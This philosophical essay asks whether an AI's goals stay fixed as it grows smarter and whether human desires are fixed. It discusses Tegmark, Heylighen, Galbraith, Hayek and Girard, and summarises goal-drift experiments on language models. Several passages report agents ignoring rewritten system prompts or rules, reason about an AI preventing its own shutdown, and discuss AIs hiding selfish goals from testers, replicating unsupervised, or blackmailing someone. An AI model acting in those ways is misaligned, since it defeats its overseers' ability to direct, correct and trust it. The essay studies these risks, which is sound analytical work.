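The physicist Max Tegmark thinks that improving an agent's understanding of the world may conflict with preserving its goals. In *Friendly Artificial Intelligence*, Tegmark (2014) imagines a machine whose goal is to get as many human souls as possible into heaven. At first it encourages compassion and church attendance. Once it fully understands human consciousness, it discovers that souls do not exist, so its goal no longer refers to anything. Tegmark worries that the same could happen to a goal such as making human life as meaningful as possible.

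Tegmark doubts that "final goal" is a clear idea when the goal concerns the whole future of the universe. Strictly defined, such a goal would have to specify how every particle should be arranged at the end of time, and time may have no end. Quantities such as entropy or computing power will stay well defined however much a machine learns, but he sees no reason to think a machine maximizing one of them would keep people alive.

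The best reply is that an agent that changes its view of what exists can translate its old goals into the new terms. Bostrom had already suggested this possibility in another footnote. People do this fairly easily in simple cases. Someone who wanted a gold ring before modern chemistry wanted a ring of heavy yellow metal that did not tarnish. When chemists identified gold as an element, she could go on wanting the ring, because nearly everything she had called gold was still gold.

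Souls are harder to translate. The machine could decide that its makers had really cared about minds, or about good character, or that they had cared about nothing real. Its old utility function does not settle which of these is right, because whoever wrote it never considered that souls might not exist. Two copies of the machine could both try to translate the goal faithfully and end up with different goals. This is a serious problem for the independence claim, because the machine would be changing its goals because it understood the world better. Happiness and freedom, which people might well ask a superintelligence to promote, look more like souls than like gold.

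A machine that maximizes expected utility might also not translate its goal. Suppose it still assigns a one-in-a-million probability to the existence of souls. If souls do not exist, every option scores the same, so only the chance that they do can affect its decision, and it will go on promoting church attendance. If it became certain that there were no souls, all its options would tie, and maximizing expected utility would give it no reason to keep its goal or to adopt any particular new one.

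Tegmark also points out that people often lose their childhood goals as they grow up and become more intelligent. He sees possible hints that more intelligent people are more likely to change their goals in response to what they learn. But growing up changes much besides intelligence. Puberty, for example, brings new desires that do not come from reasoning. A boy who wanted to be a train driver may also have wanted the job for its excitement, and may still want excitement as an adult. Children cannot choose whether to grow up, so they never make the comparison that the goal-preservation argument describes.

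Tegmark's other example is contraception. Natural selection shaped people to pass on their genes by giving them a desire for sex, and people who understand this use contraceptives anyway. He suggests that a machine might likewise come to regard the goal its makers gave it as banal. But passing on their genes was never what most of these people wanted. They kept the desires they had and ignored the purpose those desires evolved to serve. The example is a good reason to doubt that designers will give a machine the goal they intend, but it does not show that a machine would abandon a goal it actually had.

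### Tests on language models

Researchers have begun to test whether AI agents keep their assigned goals. Arike, Donoway and colleagues (2025), in *Technical Report*, had language models manage investments for a fictional firm. The system prompt, which contains a model's standing instructions, set the goal as either maximizing profits or minimizing the carbon emissions of the companies in which the model invested. No stock served both goals. In one experiment, the model traded for 30 simulated quarters under pressure from news articles and emails to pursue the other goal, though none contained an order to switch.

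Arike and colleagues measured drift as the fall in the share of the budget that the model spent on the right stocks. A model that spent 80 percent on them in a run without pressure and 60 percent in a run with pressure had a drift score of 0.2. They ran each test 20 times. With a simple prompt, models with the goal of maximizing profits scored between 0.51 and 0.93, and models with the goal of minimizing emissions scored between 0.25 and 0.37. Drift fell sharply when the prompt added that this was the model's one and only goal. Claude 3.5 Sonnet and GPT-4o, the more capable models, drifted furthest from the profit goal under the simple prompt, with scores above 0.9.

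In another experiment, the models first had to pursue profit for up to 64 quarters as a temporary step and then return to cutting emissions. In 240 runs, Claude 3.5 Sonnet never bought the wrong stocks after the switch, though in the hardest conditions it was slightly slow to sell the ones it already had. GPT-4o mini drifted substantially after only 16 quarters. Arike and colleagues suspect that models drift because they copy the pattern of their earlier actions, but most of the correlations that support this were not statistically significant.

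Menon, Saebo and colleagues (2026), in *Inherited Goal Drift*, repeated the pressure test with models from 2025 and an even more explicit prompt. In 10 runs per model, the newer models kept to the profit goal almost perfectly. The models then took over from GPT-4o mini after it had drifted for 30 quarters. Qwen3-235B and the standard version of Gemini 2.5 Flash continued the drift and generally made it worse over the next 10 quarters. Claude Sonnet 4.5, in its reasoning mode, usually recognized the right goal but had trouble acting on it. Only GPT-5.1 and GPT-5-mini consistently returned to it. Most models recovered much better in a simulated emergency room, where they had to put patients in order, so the effect depends heavily on the task.

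Menon and colleagues also had models pursue profit for 15 quarters and then rewrote the system prompt to make emissions the goal. Qwen3-235B and the standard Claude Sonnet 4.5 kept pursuing profit. They could have been protecting their original goal or simply repeating their earlier actions.

A model may also drop an assigned goal because its training has given it a stronger one. Saebo, Gibson and colleagues (2026), in *Asymmetric Goal Drift in Coding Agents Under Value Conflict*, gave three models 12 programming tasks and a rule to follow, for example to put speed before security. The code's comments contained arguments against the rule. Over ten runs, GPT-5 mini never broke the speed rule at first but broke it every time by the ninth task, while it kept following the opposite rule, which put security first. It seems to have kept a preference from its training and given up one from its prompt.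 Grok Code Fast 1 gave up a rule that protected users' privacy, so not every model leaned towards caution.

These experiments vary what a model reads rather than how intelligent it is, so they test the independence claim only indirectly. The newer models did keep their assigned goals better, but their developers had also trained them differently. The results are better evidence of whether current AIs have a settled utility function. A model whose goal depends on a few extra sentences in its prompt, or on what another model did before it, does not seem to have one.

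### Whether people have a settled goal to protect

Bostrom observes that people often seem happy to let their final goals drift, perhaps because they do not know exactly what those goals are. A woman who decides to have a child may not much like children, but she may expect to love her own child for its own sake. Bostrom suggests that she might already want to become someone who loves a child, or might want the experience of being a parent, which involves coming to love the child.

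If the woman ultimately cares only about travel and sleep, the goal-preservation rule implies that she shouldn't have the child. If she also cares about becoming a parent, it may imply that she should. To apply the rule, she has to know which of these utility functions is hers, and that may be what she is trying to work out.

Kurzweil's promise raises the same difficulty for people offered a more powerful brain. Tegmark asks whether anyone would choose an implant that raised their IQ, knowing it would also make them want to kill their loved ones. Almost everyone would refuse, so people do protect some of their goals. But suppose the implant left a man's love for his family intact and made him lose interest in his old friends and his religion. People accept a similar risk when they go to university, and many are glad afterwards. By then they are judging the change by the goals they have acquired,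 which the rule does not allow them to count in advance.

The argument also takes the agent's starting goals as given, whether they came from a programmer, evolution or an advertisement. In an earlier example, a machine made Maria love gum because gum was cheaper than cigarettes. If she followed the rule, she would agree to get her old tastes back only if doing so better satisfied her new ones, which it probably would not. She would then be protecting a desire that the machine had given her for its own convenience.

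## The objection that desire comes from evolution and bodily need

The argument that an agent will protect its goals applies to any goal, wherever it came from. The cyberneticist Francis Heylighen (2026), in *The Evolutionary Origin of Values*, thinks the origin matters a great deal. He traces wanting to the effort living things make to stay alive, and concludes that present AI systems have no wants of their own because they make no such effort. He is mainly concerned with machines, but much of his account is about animals and people, so it also bears on whether a superintelligence could find out what people want.

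### From staying alive to wanting

Heylighen observes that a river that runs dry does nothing to get its water back, while a thirsty animal will travel a long way to find a water hole. Living things are what the biologists Humberto Maturana and Francisco Varela called autopoietic, meaning self-producing. An animal's body constantly rebuilds its own proteins, membranes and organs, which takes a steady supply of food and oxygen. If the rebuilding stops, the animal dies, so some events help it to continue and others threaten it. In Heylighen's view, the difference between good and bad comes from this.

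Natural selection favours animals that can detect this difference in time. An animal that eats a poisonous berry may not live to learn from its mistake, but one that dislikes bitter tastes will spit the berry out. Donald Campbell, the founder of evolutionary epistemology, called such mechanisms vicarious selectors because they stand in for natural selection, rejecting a bad action before it can kill the animal. Pain, another vicarious selector, makes an animal pull back from a thorn before the wound becomes serious. Even a bacterium changes direction when it senses that food is getting scarcer.

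These stand-ins are sometimes wrong. Some sweet fruit is poisonous, for example. Evolution mostly dealt with this by adding new selectors to the old ones. A thorn bush causes pain only on contact, but an animal that can see the bush and imagine walking into it can avoid being hurt. Humans have further selectors in their beliefs, plans and social norms, many of which they learn from other people.

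The layers often conflict. A hungry man eats without restraint, and when he is less hungry he remembers that he wants to lose weight. An animal on its way to food may turn and run when it hears a twig crack. Heylighen claims that the body never adds these signals into a single score. Each selector responds to its own part of the situation, and a change in circumstances can change which one controls behavior. He considers this an advantage, because competing concerns prevent any one of them from being pursued to an extreme.

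### Wants that nobody can write down

If Heylighen is right, people may have no utility function to give to a machine. A man who wants cake when he is hungry but not when he is full does not prove this, because a utility function can score cake differently in each state. An animal whose selectors conflict within a single situation is harder to describe with a utility function.

Suppose a deer can go to a meadow, a wood or a riverbank. Ranked by hunger, the order is meadow, wood, riverbank. Ranked by fear, it is wood, riverbank, meadow. Ranked by thirst, it is riverbank, meadow, wood. If the deer chooses between any two places by a majority of these three selectors, it prefers the meadow to the wood, the wood to the riverbank, and the riverbank to the meadow. No set of scores can represent these preferences, because the meadow would have to score higher than itself. Real nervous systems probably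 do not work by majority vote, so the example shows only that a creature with many separate selectors need not have a utility function.

A second difficulty is that people are unaware of most of their selectors. In Heylighen's example, someone choosing a product may consider its price, safety, beauty, reliability and effect on the environment, and she keeps thinking of more criteria. Even if she stopped at 24, she would still have to decide how to measure elegance and whether sustainability matters three times as much as safety or only one and a half times.

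The story of King Midas, who wished that everything he touched would turn to gold, is the standard warning in AI research about leaving something out of a stated goal. Midas wanted to eat and to hug his family at least as much as he wanted gold. He didn't mention these wants because no earlier choice had put them at risk.

This damages the separateness claim more than the other two parts of the fixed-desire assumption, but only half of the claim is affected. Hunger and fear existed long before computers, so many human wants do exist apart from any machine that might satisfy them. The difficulty is identifying all these wants and conveying them to a machine. A machine could still learn a good approximation from what people choose and write, and Heylighen thinks language models already do this to some extent. But people have left little evidence of what they want in situations nobody has faced,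 and a superintelligence would create many such situations. Midas, for example, never had to choose between gold and food before his wish, so his earlier behavior could not have shown which he preferred.

### A thousand shards of desire

Eliezer Yudkowsky's essay *Thou Art Godshatter* (2007) gives much the same account of where human wants come from. Yudkowsky, who writes about the dangers of AI, asks why people want anything besides passing on their genes, since natural selection favours nothing else. He answers that early animals could not plan far enough ahead to see that eating fruit in autumn would help them survive the winter, mate in spring and have young in summer. But they could learn to repeat whatever felt good, so evolution made sugar, fat, sex and useful allies rewarding.

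When human ancestors became able to plan, they used that ability to pursue what they already found rewarding. Evolution could not easily rebuild the brain around the single goal of reproduction. Instead, in Yudkowsky's words, "one pure utility function splintered into a thousand shards of desire". People therefore invented condoms and cookies, and they listen to Bach whether or not it helps them have children.

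Yudkowsky is glad of this, since he does not want the galaxies filled with efficient replicators. But nothing guaranteed that evolution would produce these particular wants, and a mind with another history could easily lack them. In later work he argued that people could lose most of what they value if a powerful AI pursued only part of it. Heylighen retells Yudkowsky's example of an AI that is supposed to maximize happiness, measures it by counting smiling faces, and so fills the universe with tiny artificial smiles.

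Heylighen and Yudkowsky agree on the origin of human wants but disagree about what follows for machines. Heylighen finds it reassuring that AI does not share our evolutionary past, because that past made people greedy for power and status. Yudkowsky finds this worrying, because the same past also made people love their children. An AI that wanted something else and was very good at getting it could destroy what people care about without hating anyone.

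Much depends on whether language models pick up human values along with human knowledge. Heylighen thinks they do, because the people who wrote the texts used both at once. His further argument, that AI will be submissive and eager to please because developers and users select it for usefulness, is weaker. Natural selection favoured people who passed on their genes, but most of them wanted sex and sugar rather than to pass on genes. Selection for usefulness could likewise produce a system that wants whatever tended to accompany usefulness during training. For example, some chatbots please users in the moment by going along with their delusions, but this does them harm, and Heylighen himself notes that the results are sometimes terrible.

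*Thou Art Godshatter* partly supports the claim that human wants are stable, since the desire for sex has outlasted its evolutionary purpose. But new technology can still make people want new things by acting on old reward systems. Maria, the smoker from the earlier examples, craves cigarettes because nicotine acts on a reward system in her brain that evolved long before cigarettes existed.

This support weakens if people replace their bodies, as Kurzweil expects. Someone without a stomach would feel hungry only if engineers, who would have to decide how strong to make the feeling, simulated hunger. She might have no feelings at all if Heylighen is right that feelings require a body that has to keep itself going. He does not rule out an artificial body of this kind, but he thinks engineers are far from being able to build one. The objection therefore makes the stability claim doubtful only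 for people who substantially change their bodies.

### Whether machines can have wants of their own

Heylighen calls AI allopoietic, meaning that it produces something other than itself. Staff and equipment provide the electricity and cooling that a data centre needs, and the program does nothing to secure them. He accepts that a language model prefers some answers to others because people have trained it to. He calls these acquired preferences and distinguishes them from an organism's inherent values, which guide it whether or not anyone has asked it a question.

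Bruiger (2021), in *The Value Alignment Problem*, had already made a similar distinction. He argues that the only final goal of a truly autonomous agent is its own existence. A chess computer such as Deep Blue does not care whether it exists, so it would not take over the internet to improve its chess unless someone told it to. Bruiger thinks Bostrom and Omohundro have it backwards when they treat self-preservation as a means to other goals.

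The computer scientist Robin K. Hill, writing in Communications of the ACM, asks where in a computer a desire could be. She considers the Turing machine, a simple mathematical model of computing made up of symbols, states and rules for moving between them. A programmer can easily write a line that assigns the machine a goal, but Hill finds nothing in the model that would produce a goal by itself. She points out that nobody thinks a printer wants paper when it prints one blank page after another.

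These arguments may be right about wanting in the full sense, but the danger Bostrom describes does not depend on it. If an AI can foresee that being switched off would make it fail at a task, it has a reason to prevent the shutdown, whether or not it has feelings about its own existence. Bruiger replies that the AI would need a concept of its own existence and an instruction to remove obstacles. Language models can learn from text what it means to shut down a program, so the first condition is not hard to meet. A user who tells an agent to finish a job whatever happens has more or less given it the instruction.

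Jebari and Lundborg (2020), in *Artificial superintelligence and its limits*, ask how a machine could acquire a new desire. They compare beliefs to a map and desires to destinations. A better map helps an agent reach a destination but doesn't provide one. For example, an agent can check a belief about rain by looking out of the window, but what it sees doesn't determine whether to want rain. They conclude that an agent must derive new desires from old ones or get them from an outside source, such as a programmer or natural selection.

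Jebari and Lundborg's second point is that desires differ in how widely they can guide behaviour. They call a rabbit's desire to satisfy its hunger productive because it can lead to different actions in many situations. When the rabbit sees salad, for example, it forms a new desire to eat it. AlphaZero, a program that plays chess better than any human, has the very unproductive desire to arrange the pieces on a board into a winning position. If it wanted to win chess matches more generally, it might try to persuade people to play. They argue that getting better at chess could never turn AlphaZero's narrow desire into a broad one.

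This supports the independence claim. It also has a consequence for people that Jebari and Lundborg do not discuss. Even if greater intelligence alone cannot give people new final goals, an outside source can, such as a machine that talks to them every day.

Richard Ngo, in *Reply to Jebari and Lundborg on Artificial Superintelligence*, argues that desires cannot all come from earlier ones, because then none could ever begin, and that training can create an AI's first desire. A program that plays the computer game StarCraft has no desires before training. Training changes its internal settings, and afterwards it tries to win. We can treat the training process as outside the program, or treat the two as one system. In the second case, the system has acquired a desire from within, which Jebari and Lundborg say cannot happen.

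Jebari and Lundborg could reply that training is an outside source of desire, which they allow. But their conclusion would then be much less reassuring, because they have shown at most that a narrow program will not develop broad desires just by thinking, and developers now train language models on a huge range of tasks. They also consider a machine that wants to make iron and, as it gets smarter, starts clearing towns that stand on iron ore. They doubt that anyone would build such a machine by mistake, but they leave the full argument for another occasion.

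### Selection and selfishness

AI might also acquire selfish desires by evolving. The AI safety researcher Dan Hendrycks argues that AI systems already meet the biologist Richard Lewontin's three conditions for natural selection: individuals differ, the differences affect how well they survive and reproduce, and their descendants inherit the differences. Hendrycks expects competition between companies and between states to favour AI systems that deceive and seek power.

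In *The Selfish Machine?*, Boudry and Friederich (2025) reply that dog breeding meets the same conditions. Many breeds are meek and obedient because people killed aggressive dogs or did not let them breed. Selection tends to produce selfishness when it is blind, meaning that nobody chooses which individuals reproduce. Companies choose which AI models to develop and release, and they can discard one that shows signs of deceit.

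Boudry and Friederich do not think that competition has to change this. Airlines compete fiercely, yet flying has become much safer because passengers care about safety and regulators enforce it. They add that a domesticated system is not necessarily safe, because some breeders want vicious dogs and an army might want an AI that is good at killing.

The comparison with breeding also shows how selection can go wrong. Boudry and Friederich use the example of early potato farmers, who knew nothing about genes, to show that people have long managed to select for traits without understanding how they work. But the farmers' potatoes sometimes turned out to be poisonous, even though the farmers had not selected for poison. AI developers also understand little of what goes on inside their systems, and they could select for good answers and get an unwanted goal as well.

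A system that already had selfish goals might hide them from its testers. Boudry and Friederich answer that this assumes the selfishness that evolution was supposed to explain. They are right that the possibility doesn't support Hendrycks's theory. But if training produced such a goal by accident, testers might still have trouble finding and removing it.

Boudry and Friederich agree with Hendrycks that if AI systems "went feral", copying themselves without human supervision and competing for money and computing time, blind selection would favour the ones that spread best. Heylighen similarly warns at the end of his paper that if AI agents could replicate and their copies varied, they might evolve into something like highly intelligent computer viruses and compete with people for electricity. Boudry, Friederich and Heylighen therefore think AI lacks a drive to survive because of how people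 currently make it, and that people could start making it differently.

Heylighen cites Boudry and Friederich when he dismisses the idea that a selfish AI might overpower humanity. They are more cautious and warn readers against complacency. They also set aside the argument that almost any goal gives an agent a reason to preserve itself and gain resources. Boudry later wrote in *Why AI Is Not About to Go Feral* (Quillette, 2026) that this argument depends on contested assumptions about how thinking relates to motivation, while natural selection is a proven way to produce selfish creatures. That may be a good reason to worry more about selection, but it does not refute the argument about goals.

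### Chess and the limits of calculation

In a separate reply to that argument, Heylighen claims that an agent with one overriding goal could never work out how to pursue it. In chess, a player has about 30 possible moves at each turn, and Heylighen assumes about 60 turns in a game. That gives 30^60, or about 4 × 10^88, possible sequences, more than the number of particles in the universe. A language model that writes a 500-word answer from a vocabulary of 10,000 words has 10^2000 possible answers, too many for any computer to check.

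An intelligent system therefore has to know what is relevant without examining everything. AI researchers call this the frame problem. In Heylighen's view, living things solve it by having many values. Hunger and fear direct an animal's attention to food and danger, so it ignores nearly everything else. An AI that cared only about making paperclips would have no such filters. It could not even finish listing possible obstacles, which would include termites, sunspots, burrowing rodents and every living person.

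His arithmetic is correct, but AlphaZero beats every human player without checking all the sequences. By playing against itself, it learned to estimate which positions tend to lead to a win, and it looks mainly at the promising moves. A program that looks six moves ahead has to check 729 million sequences if it considers all 30 moves each time, but only 729 if it considers the three that look best. It will sometimes miss the best move, but it only has to play better than its opponent. AlphaZero also learned what was relevant from a single goal, so an agent does not need a collection of competing values to solve this problem.

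Heylighen accepts that such shortcuts work, but points out that most of them apply only to one kind of problem, and that the real world has no fixed list of moves. This is a reasonable objection to relying on AlphaZero. Language models are a better test because, as he says himself, they avoid the frame problem on almost any subject. They never find the best of the 10^2000 possible answers, but they often write a good one. A system that can write a helpful answer without exact calculation can also make a harmful plan without it, just as human conquerors made plans without a complete list of obstacles.

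Heylighen gives good reasons to think that nobody can write down a complete utility function for human values. He also shows that no agent can calculate the best way to serve a complicated goal. But "make more paperclips" is easy to write down, and an agent can pursue it with rough plans that it corrects as it goes. Such an agent would be imperfect because of the limits of calculation, but it could still do a great deal of damage.

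Heylighen's more promising argument is that a language model gets its sense of relevance from human writing, which teaches it what steps are plausible, so it would never suggest making paperclips out of people. This may well be true of such a bizarre plan, but human writing also describes plenty of frauds, coups and poisonings. In one of Heylighen's own examples, a user is about to lose his job and the AI looks for material to blackmail his boss. Heylighen expects safety training to prevent this. If he is right that such training is necessary, learning what people find plausible does not guarantee that a model will act ethically.

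### Preferences measured in language models

Mazeika and colleagues (2025), in *Utility Engineering*, tested whether a utility function could describe the preferences of language models. They showed the models pairs of outcomes from a list of 500 and asked which outcome they preferred. They repeated the questions and reversed the order of the options, since a model may favour the first one. They then looked for a set of utilities that would predict the answers.

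In their statistical model, each outcome has an average utility, μ, and a variance, σ², which allows for inconsistent answers. The probability that a language model chooses A over B is

P(A over B) = Φ[(μ_A − μ_B) / √(σ_A² + σ_B²)],

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution, which turns the result into a probability. If A and B have the same average utility, the language model should choose each half the time. If A's average is 1 point higher and both variances are 0.5, it should choose A about 84 percent of the time.

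The deer in the earlier example would fit this formula badly, because its preferences are circular. Mazeika and colleagues found that circular preferences became rarer as language models became more capable, and their probability fell below 1 percent in the largest models. A single utility function also predicted the choices of more capable models more accurately. Among the disturbing results, GPT-4o's answers implied that it would trade about ten American lives for one Japanese life. This conflicts with Heylighen's expectation that models will learn conventional morality from human writing.

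*Randomness, Not Representation* (Khan, Casper and Hadfield-Menell, 2025) gives reasons to be careful with such results. It found that the cultural values models expressed could change considerably with small differences in how the researchers presented the questions. Mazeika and colleagues reported that their results held up fairly well when they reworded or translated the questions. The two groups asked different things, so both could be right. But a forced choice also hides indifference, because a model with no view about two outcomes still has to name one. If it chooses by some consistent habit, the habit will look like a preference.

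Even perfectly coherent answers would not show that a model has a drive to survive. The deer has strong drives despite having no utility function, and a language model may have something close to one without having any drives. Heylighen defines values as systematic preferences and accepts that models acquire them, so he can accept most of these findings, but they count against his claim that no single utility function could capture the values a model has learned.

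Actions are better evidence than questionnaire answers. In the 2026 coding tests described earlier, GPT-5 mini seems to have put a preference from its training ahead of its instructions. In other tests that year, AI agents pursued goals nobody had given them. These results are hard to reconcile with Heylighen's view that an AI has only the goals its users give it. They do not show that the agents felt anything or wanted survival for its own sake, but that may matter little to people who have to deal with the agents' behaviour.

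Mazeika and colleagues found that more capable models had more coherent preferences, which might also seem to threaten the independence claim. Heylighen would expect intelligence and values to develop together, because he thinks knowledge and values are inseparable. Yet he also says that if a model keeps making moral mistakes, developers can retrain it more easily than they could retrain a person. If they can correct its values and leave most of its knowledge intact, then values and knowledge are separable.

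This objection therefore does not refute the independence claim, because training a larger model on more text changes much besides its intelligence. Similarly, a student may leave law school both cleverer and much keener on rules, but her teachers could have caused both changes.

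## The objection that people learn what to want from one another

Heylighen counts social norms, which people learn from others, among the things that guide human behaviour. Several older theories give such learning a much larger role. According to them, hunger comes with the body, but most of what a well-fed person wants comes from producers, neighbours and admired strangers. If these theories are right, the makers of a machine could identify every want people have today and still miss some that matter, because those wants would not exist yet. The machine might also help shape those future wants.

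### Galbraith's dependence effect

In *The Affluent Society*, Galbraith (1958) questioned whether rich countries urgently need to produce more goods. Most economists thought they did, and he traced this view to two propositions. The first is that wants do not become noticeably less urgent as people satisfy more of them, or at least that nobody can show that they do. The second is that wants originate in the consumer's own personality, so economists can take them as given.

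The first proposition seems to conflict with diminishing marginal utility, the principle that each further unit of a good adds less satisfaction than the one before. A hungry family gains a lot from a second loaf of bread but almost nothing from a tenth. If people buy the most important things first, whatever they buy later should matter less. Galbraith wrote that economists avoided this conclusion by refusing to compare a person's satisfactions at different times. In their view, a man who once had a leaking roof and can now afford cable television has become a different man, and nobody can measure whether he enjoys the television less than he enjoyed getting dry.

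Galbraith admitted that he could not prove them wrong about this, so he attacked the other proposition. He argued that in a rich society "wants are increasingly created by the process by which they are satisfied", which he called the dependence effect. It works passively when one family's new car makes the neighbours want one, and actively when producers advertise. He thought advertising could sway only people so far from physical need that they did not already know what they wanted, since nobody has to tell a hungry man that he needs food. A later edition puts the cost of advertising in 1987 at about $110 billion, which he considered too much to leave out of a theory of demand.

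As Econlib points out, Galbraith did not object to wants with bizarre or frivolous origins. In his example, if demons gave a man a passion for silk shirts one morning and for chamber pots the next, it would make sense to find him the goods. But if the man had raised the demons himself, and his efforts to calm them only stirred them up, he might do better with fewer demons. In the same way, producers cannot claim credit for satisfying wants they created. Galbraith concluded that higher production might leave people no better off, because they would have more wants as well as more goods. Altman's remark that expectations will rise with capabilities implies something similar, but Galbraith also explains why they rise.

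This explanation fits some promises about the singularity better than others. Davis (2021), in *Whose Singularity?*, argues that a wish for immortality among futurists and technology executives motivates the corporate pursuit of general AI. Yet he writes that people have perhaps always looked for a way to cheat death, so no advertiser had to invent that want. The explanation better fits the demand Altman foresees for ever more AI, because the companies that supply the AI also promote it.

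### Hayek's reply

The economist Friedrich Hayek answered Galbraith in a 1961 article, included in the Mises Institute's *Hayek for the 21st Century* (2025). He agreed that people would not want most of the comforts of civilization if nobody provided them, and thought that probably only the wants for food, shelter and sex are innate. But he said it did not follow that the other wants are unimportant. He pointed out that nobody felt a need for literature before it existed, and that he had not been born with his taste for Jane Austen. He asked whether it was also reprehensible that schools employ writers to give children a taste for poetry.

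Hayek is right that a want can matter even if production created it, and Galbraith sometimes denies this, as when he writes that contrived wants "cannot be urgent". Hayek's reply is weaker against Galbraith's narrower claim that producers cannot justify their output just by pointing to wants they caused. Galbraith compared economists to a humanitarian who collects money for more hospital beds and refuses to notice that the town doctor is knocking over pedestrians with his car to keep the beds full. The injured pedestrians urgently need beds, but the town would be better off if the doctor stopped injuring people.

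The novelist and the doctor both create the need they serve. But a reader is better off with a taste for Austen and a shelf of her novels than with neither, while a pedestrian is worse off with a broken leg and a hospital bed. Cigarettes are more like the broken leg. Maria's first few packs created a craving that later packs relieved, and she now wishes she did not have it. Galbraith writes as if most wants that producers create were like this, and Hayek as if most were like literature. Neither gives a general way to tell the two kinds of want apart.

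Hayek also argued that producers influence wants without determining them. Each company tries to make people want its product, but so do its competitors, and consumers also learn from one another. Hayek thought that even if each consumer heard from only one producer, the example of other people would soon offset the harm. Economics textbooks made a similar point against Galbraith by citing the Edsel, a radically designed car that Ford tried to market and consumers would not buy. Galbraith recalled this with some amusement in 1998, and judged that economists had since accepted that consumers are not fully sovereign. The Edsel's failure shows that a company cannot sell whatever it likes, but companies together could still have a large effect on what people want.

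Hayek conceded that Galbraith's conclusions would have some validity if a producer could deliberately determine what consumers wanted, but he thought companies in 1961 plainly could not. A superintelligence that advised nearly everyone would come closer to having that power. It would have few rivals, and a user's friends, whose example might otherwise have corrected its influence, would be taking its advice too. Zuckerberg's plan for separate agents with different users would preserve more of the competition that Hayek relied on, unless one company trained most of the agents.

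The two men are closer on the separateness claim than their quarrel suggests. In a 1946 lecture in the same Mises Institute collection, Hayek wrote that economists should not treat consumers' wishes as given facts. He argued that what people want and what they will pay have to be discovered through competition, and that people learn what there is to want partly from advertisements. Hayek took this as a reason to leave the discovery to markets, but it is also a reason to doubt that anyone could collect people's wants first and satisfy them afterwards.

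The stability claim holds up better in this dispute. The Independent Institute's *Steve Jobs and John Kenneth Galbraith on the Dependence Effect* quotes Jobs, then head of Apple, as saying that people often "don't know what they want until you show it to them". Nobody wanted an iPad before Apple made one. But someone who buys an iPad mostly wants to watch films, read and talk to friends, so Apple may have given her only a new instrumental goal. Stigler and Becker would say that her tastes had not changed.

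Researchers could test the dependence effect. If it is real, people should buy less of a luxury after a government bans advertising for it, and feel no worse off. Lower sales alone would not confirm the effect, because people might not have heard about something they would have enjoyed. Researchers would also have to measure how satisfied people were, and whether those who had never seen the luxury felt that anything was missing.

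### Girard on wanting what others want

Galbraith mentions imitation mainly to introduce his discussion of advertising, but the French literary theorist René Girard made it the basis of a general account of desire. He described desire as a triangle of a subject, an object, and a model whose own desire shows the subject that the object is worth having. The usual picture of desire, a straight line from a person to a thing, leaves out the model. Don Quixote, one of Girard's main examples, wants to be a wandering knight because he has read about the knight Amadis of Gaul.

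Girard thought that people learn desires by imitation, but not basic needs such as hunger. In a passage from *Violence and the Sacred* (1972) that appears in McMahon's *The Reason for Desire*, he says that once people have met these needs, or sometimes before, they desire intensely without knowing what they desire. Each of them feels that he lacks "being", a kind of fullness that someone else seems to possess, and he looks to that person to find out what to want. He assumes that anything so admirable a person wants must be able to make its owner more complete.

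Whether imitation leads to conflict depends on how close the model is. Girard called a distant model an external mediator (Belangia, 2014). Don Quixote will never meet his model Amadis, so the two cannot fight over anything. An internal mediator lives in the same world as the subject and can want the same object. Suppose Anna starts to want a job because her colleague Ben wants it. Ben notices and becomes more determined to get it, which makes the job look even more desirable to Anna. According to an outline of Girard's theory from MIT OpenCourseWare, *René Girard's Concept of Mediated Desire*, this rivalry both shows people what to acquire and hinders them from acquiring it.

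A superintelligence could easily end some of these conflicts. If two children want the same toy, and each would be content with one like it, a second toy solves the problem. The New World Encyclopedia's *Rene Girard* notes that the objects people compete for most are scarce. A machine could make many of them plentiful. But a second toy will not help if each child wants to have something the other doesn't. And Girard thought the strongest desires were hardly about the object. In *Chapter 2* of an online study of Girard, Bi calls these desires metaphysical, because the person wants the object in order to be like its owner. If Anna gets a job just like Ben's and still does not feel like Ben, she will look for something else that he has.

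A simple formula shows how far abundance can help when people compare themselves with others. Let a person's satisfaction be

*S* = *x* − *k* × *y*,

where *x* is what she has, *y* is what her neighbours have on average, and *k* is how much the comparison matters to her. Suppose everyone starts with 10 units of wealth and a machine raises this to 1,000. If *k* is 0.5, her satisfaction rises from 5 to 500. If *k* is 1, so that she cares only about being ahead, it is 0 both before and after. No amount of production can put everyone ahead of everyone else. Galbraith cites a similar point from the economist John Maynard Keynes, who distinguished needs that people feel whatever their neighbours have from needs to feel superior. Keynes thought the second kind might be insatiable, because they rise with the general level.

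For most wants, *k* is probably well below 1. Hayek objected that Keynes's two classes are extremes, and that most of civilized life consists of things people want because they know they exist, not because they need them to survive or to impress anyone. Someone who reads Trollope on a friend's recommendation has learned a want from the friend, but he loses nothing when the friend buys a second copy. If Girard's theory treats all learning from others as the start of a contest, it overstates how common rivalry is.

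The theory predicts that people will want things more when they see others wanting them, and that close models will cause more conflict than distant ones. Researchers can test both predictions, but Girard's stronger claim, that nearly all desire beyond basic need has a model, is much harder to test. If a woman collects beetles and nobody she knows cares about them, a follower of Girard can suggest a teacher she has forgotten or a book she once read. Stigler and Becker's hidden prices are hard to test for the same reason.

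### Žižek on desire and what is missing

For Girard, people lack something that others seem to have. The psychoanalyst Jacques Lacan thought that desire itself depends on a lack that no object can remove. A child who asks for sweets may also want his mother's attention. She gives him the sweets, and he soon asks for something else. The sweets met his request but gave him only part of what he wanted, and he could not have said what was missing. On this view, an obstacle can help create the desire it frustrates, because the child can go on imagining that whatever it keeps from him would satisfy him completely.

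The Slovenian philosopher Slavoj Žižek applies this idea to the singularity in his book *Hegel in a Wired Brain* (2020) and in related essays. He uses "singularity" to mean a shared awareness that people would enter by linking their brains to machines and, through them, to one another. He attributes this vision to Kurzweil. An essay in The Philosophical Salon warns against dismissing the wired brain as an illusion, because that would be a way of avoiding the threat. Žižek's objection therefore applies even if the technology works.

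Part of the objection concerns language. Engineers who want to send thoughts from brain to brain assume that each thought is complete before a person puts it into words. According to Mutterings of the Alley's *Notes on Zizek's 'Apocalypse in a Wired Mind'* (2022), a blogger's account of one of the essays, Žižek replies that people find out what they think by saying it. If the same is true of wants, a scanner that read Maria's brain before she spoke might find several half-formed impulses and no settled wish.

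The other part of the objection concerns satisfaction. According to Mutterings of the Alley, Žižek holds that what people desired seems worthless if they get it without the delays and obstacles that made it desirable. Kurzweil, for example, wants a replica of his father, and his father's absence may be part of what makes the wish so important to him. A replica that was always available for conversation might disappoint him even if it were perfect. It might also make him very happy, and Žižek's argument does not rule that out.

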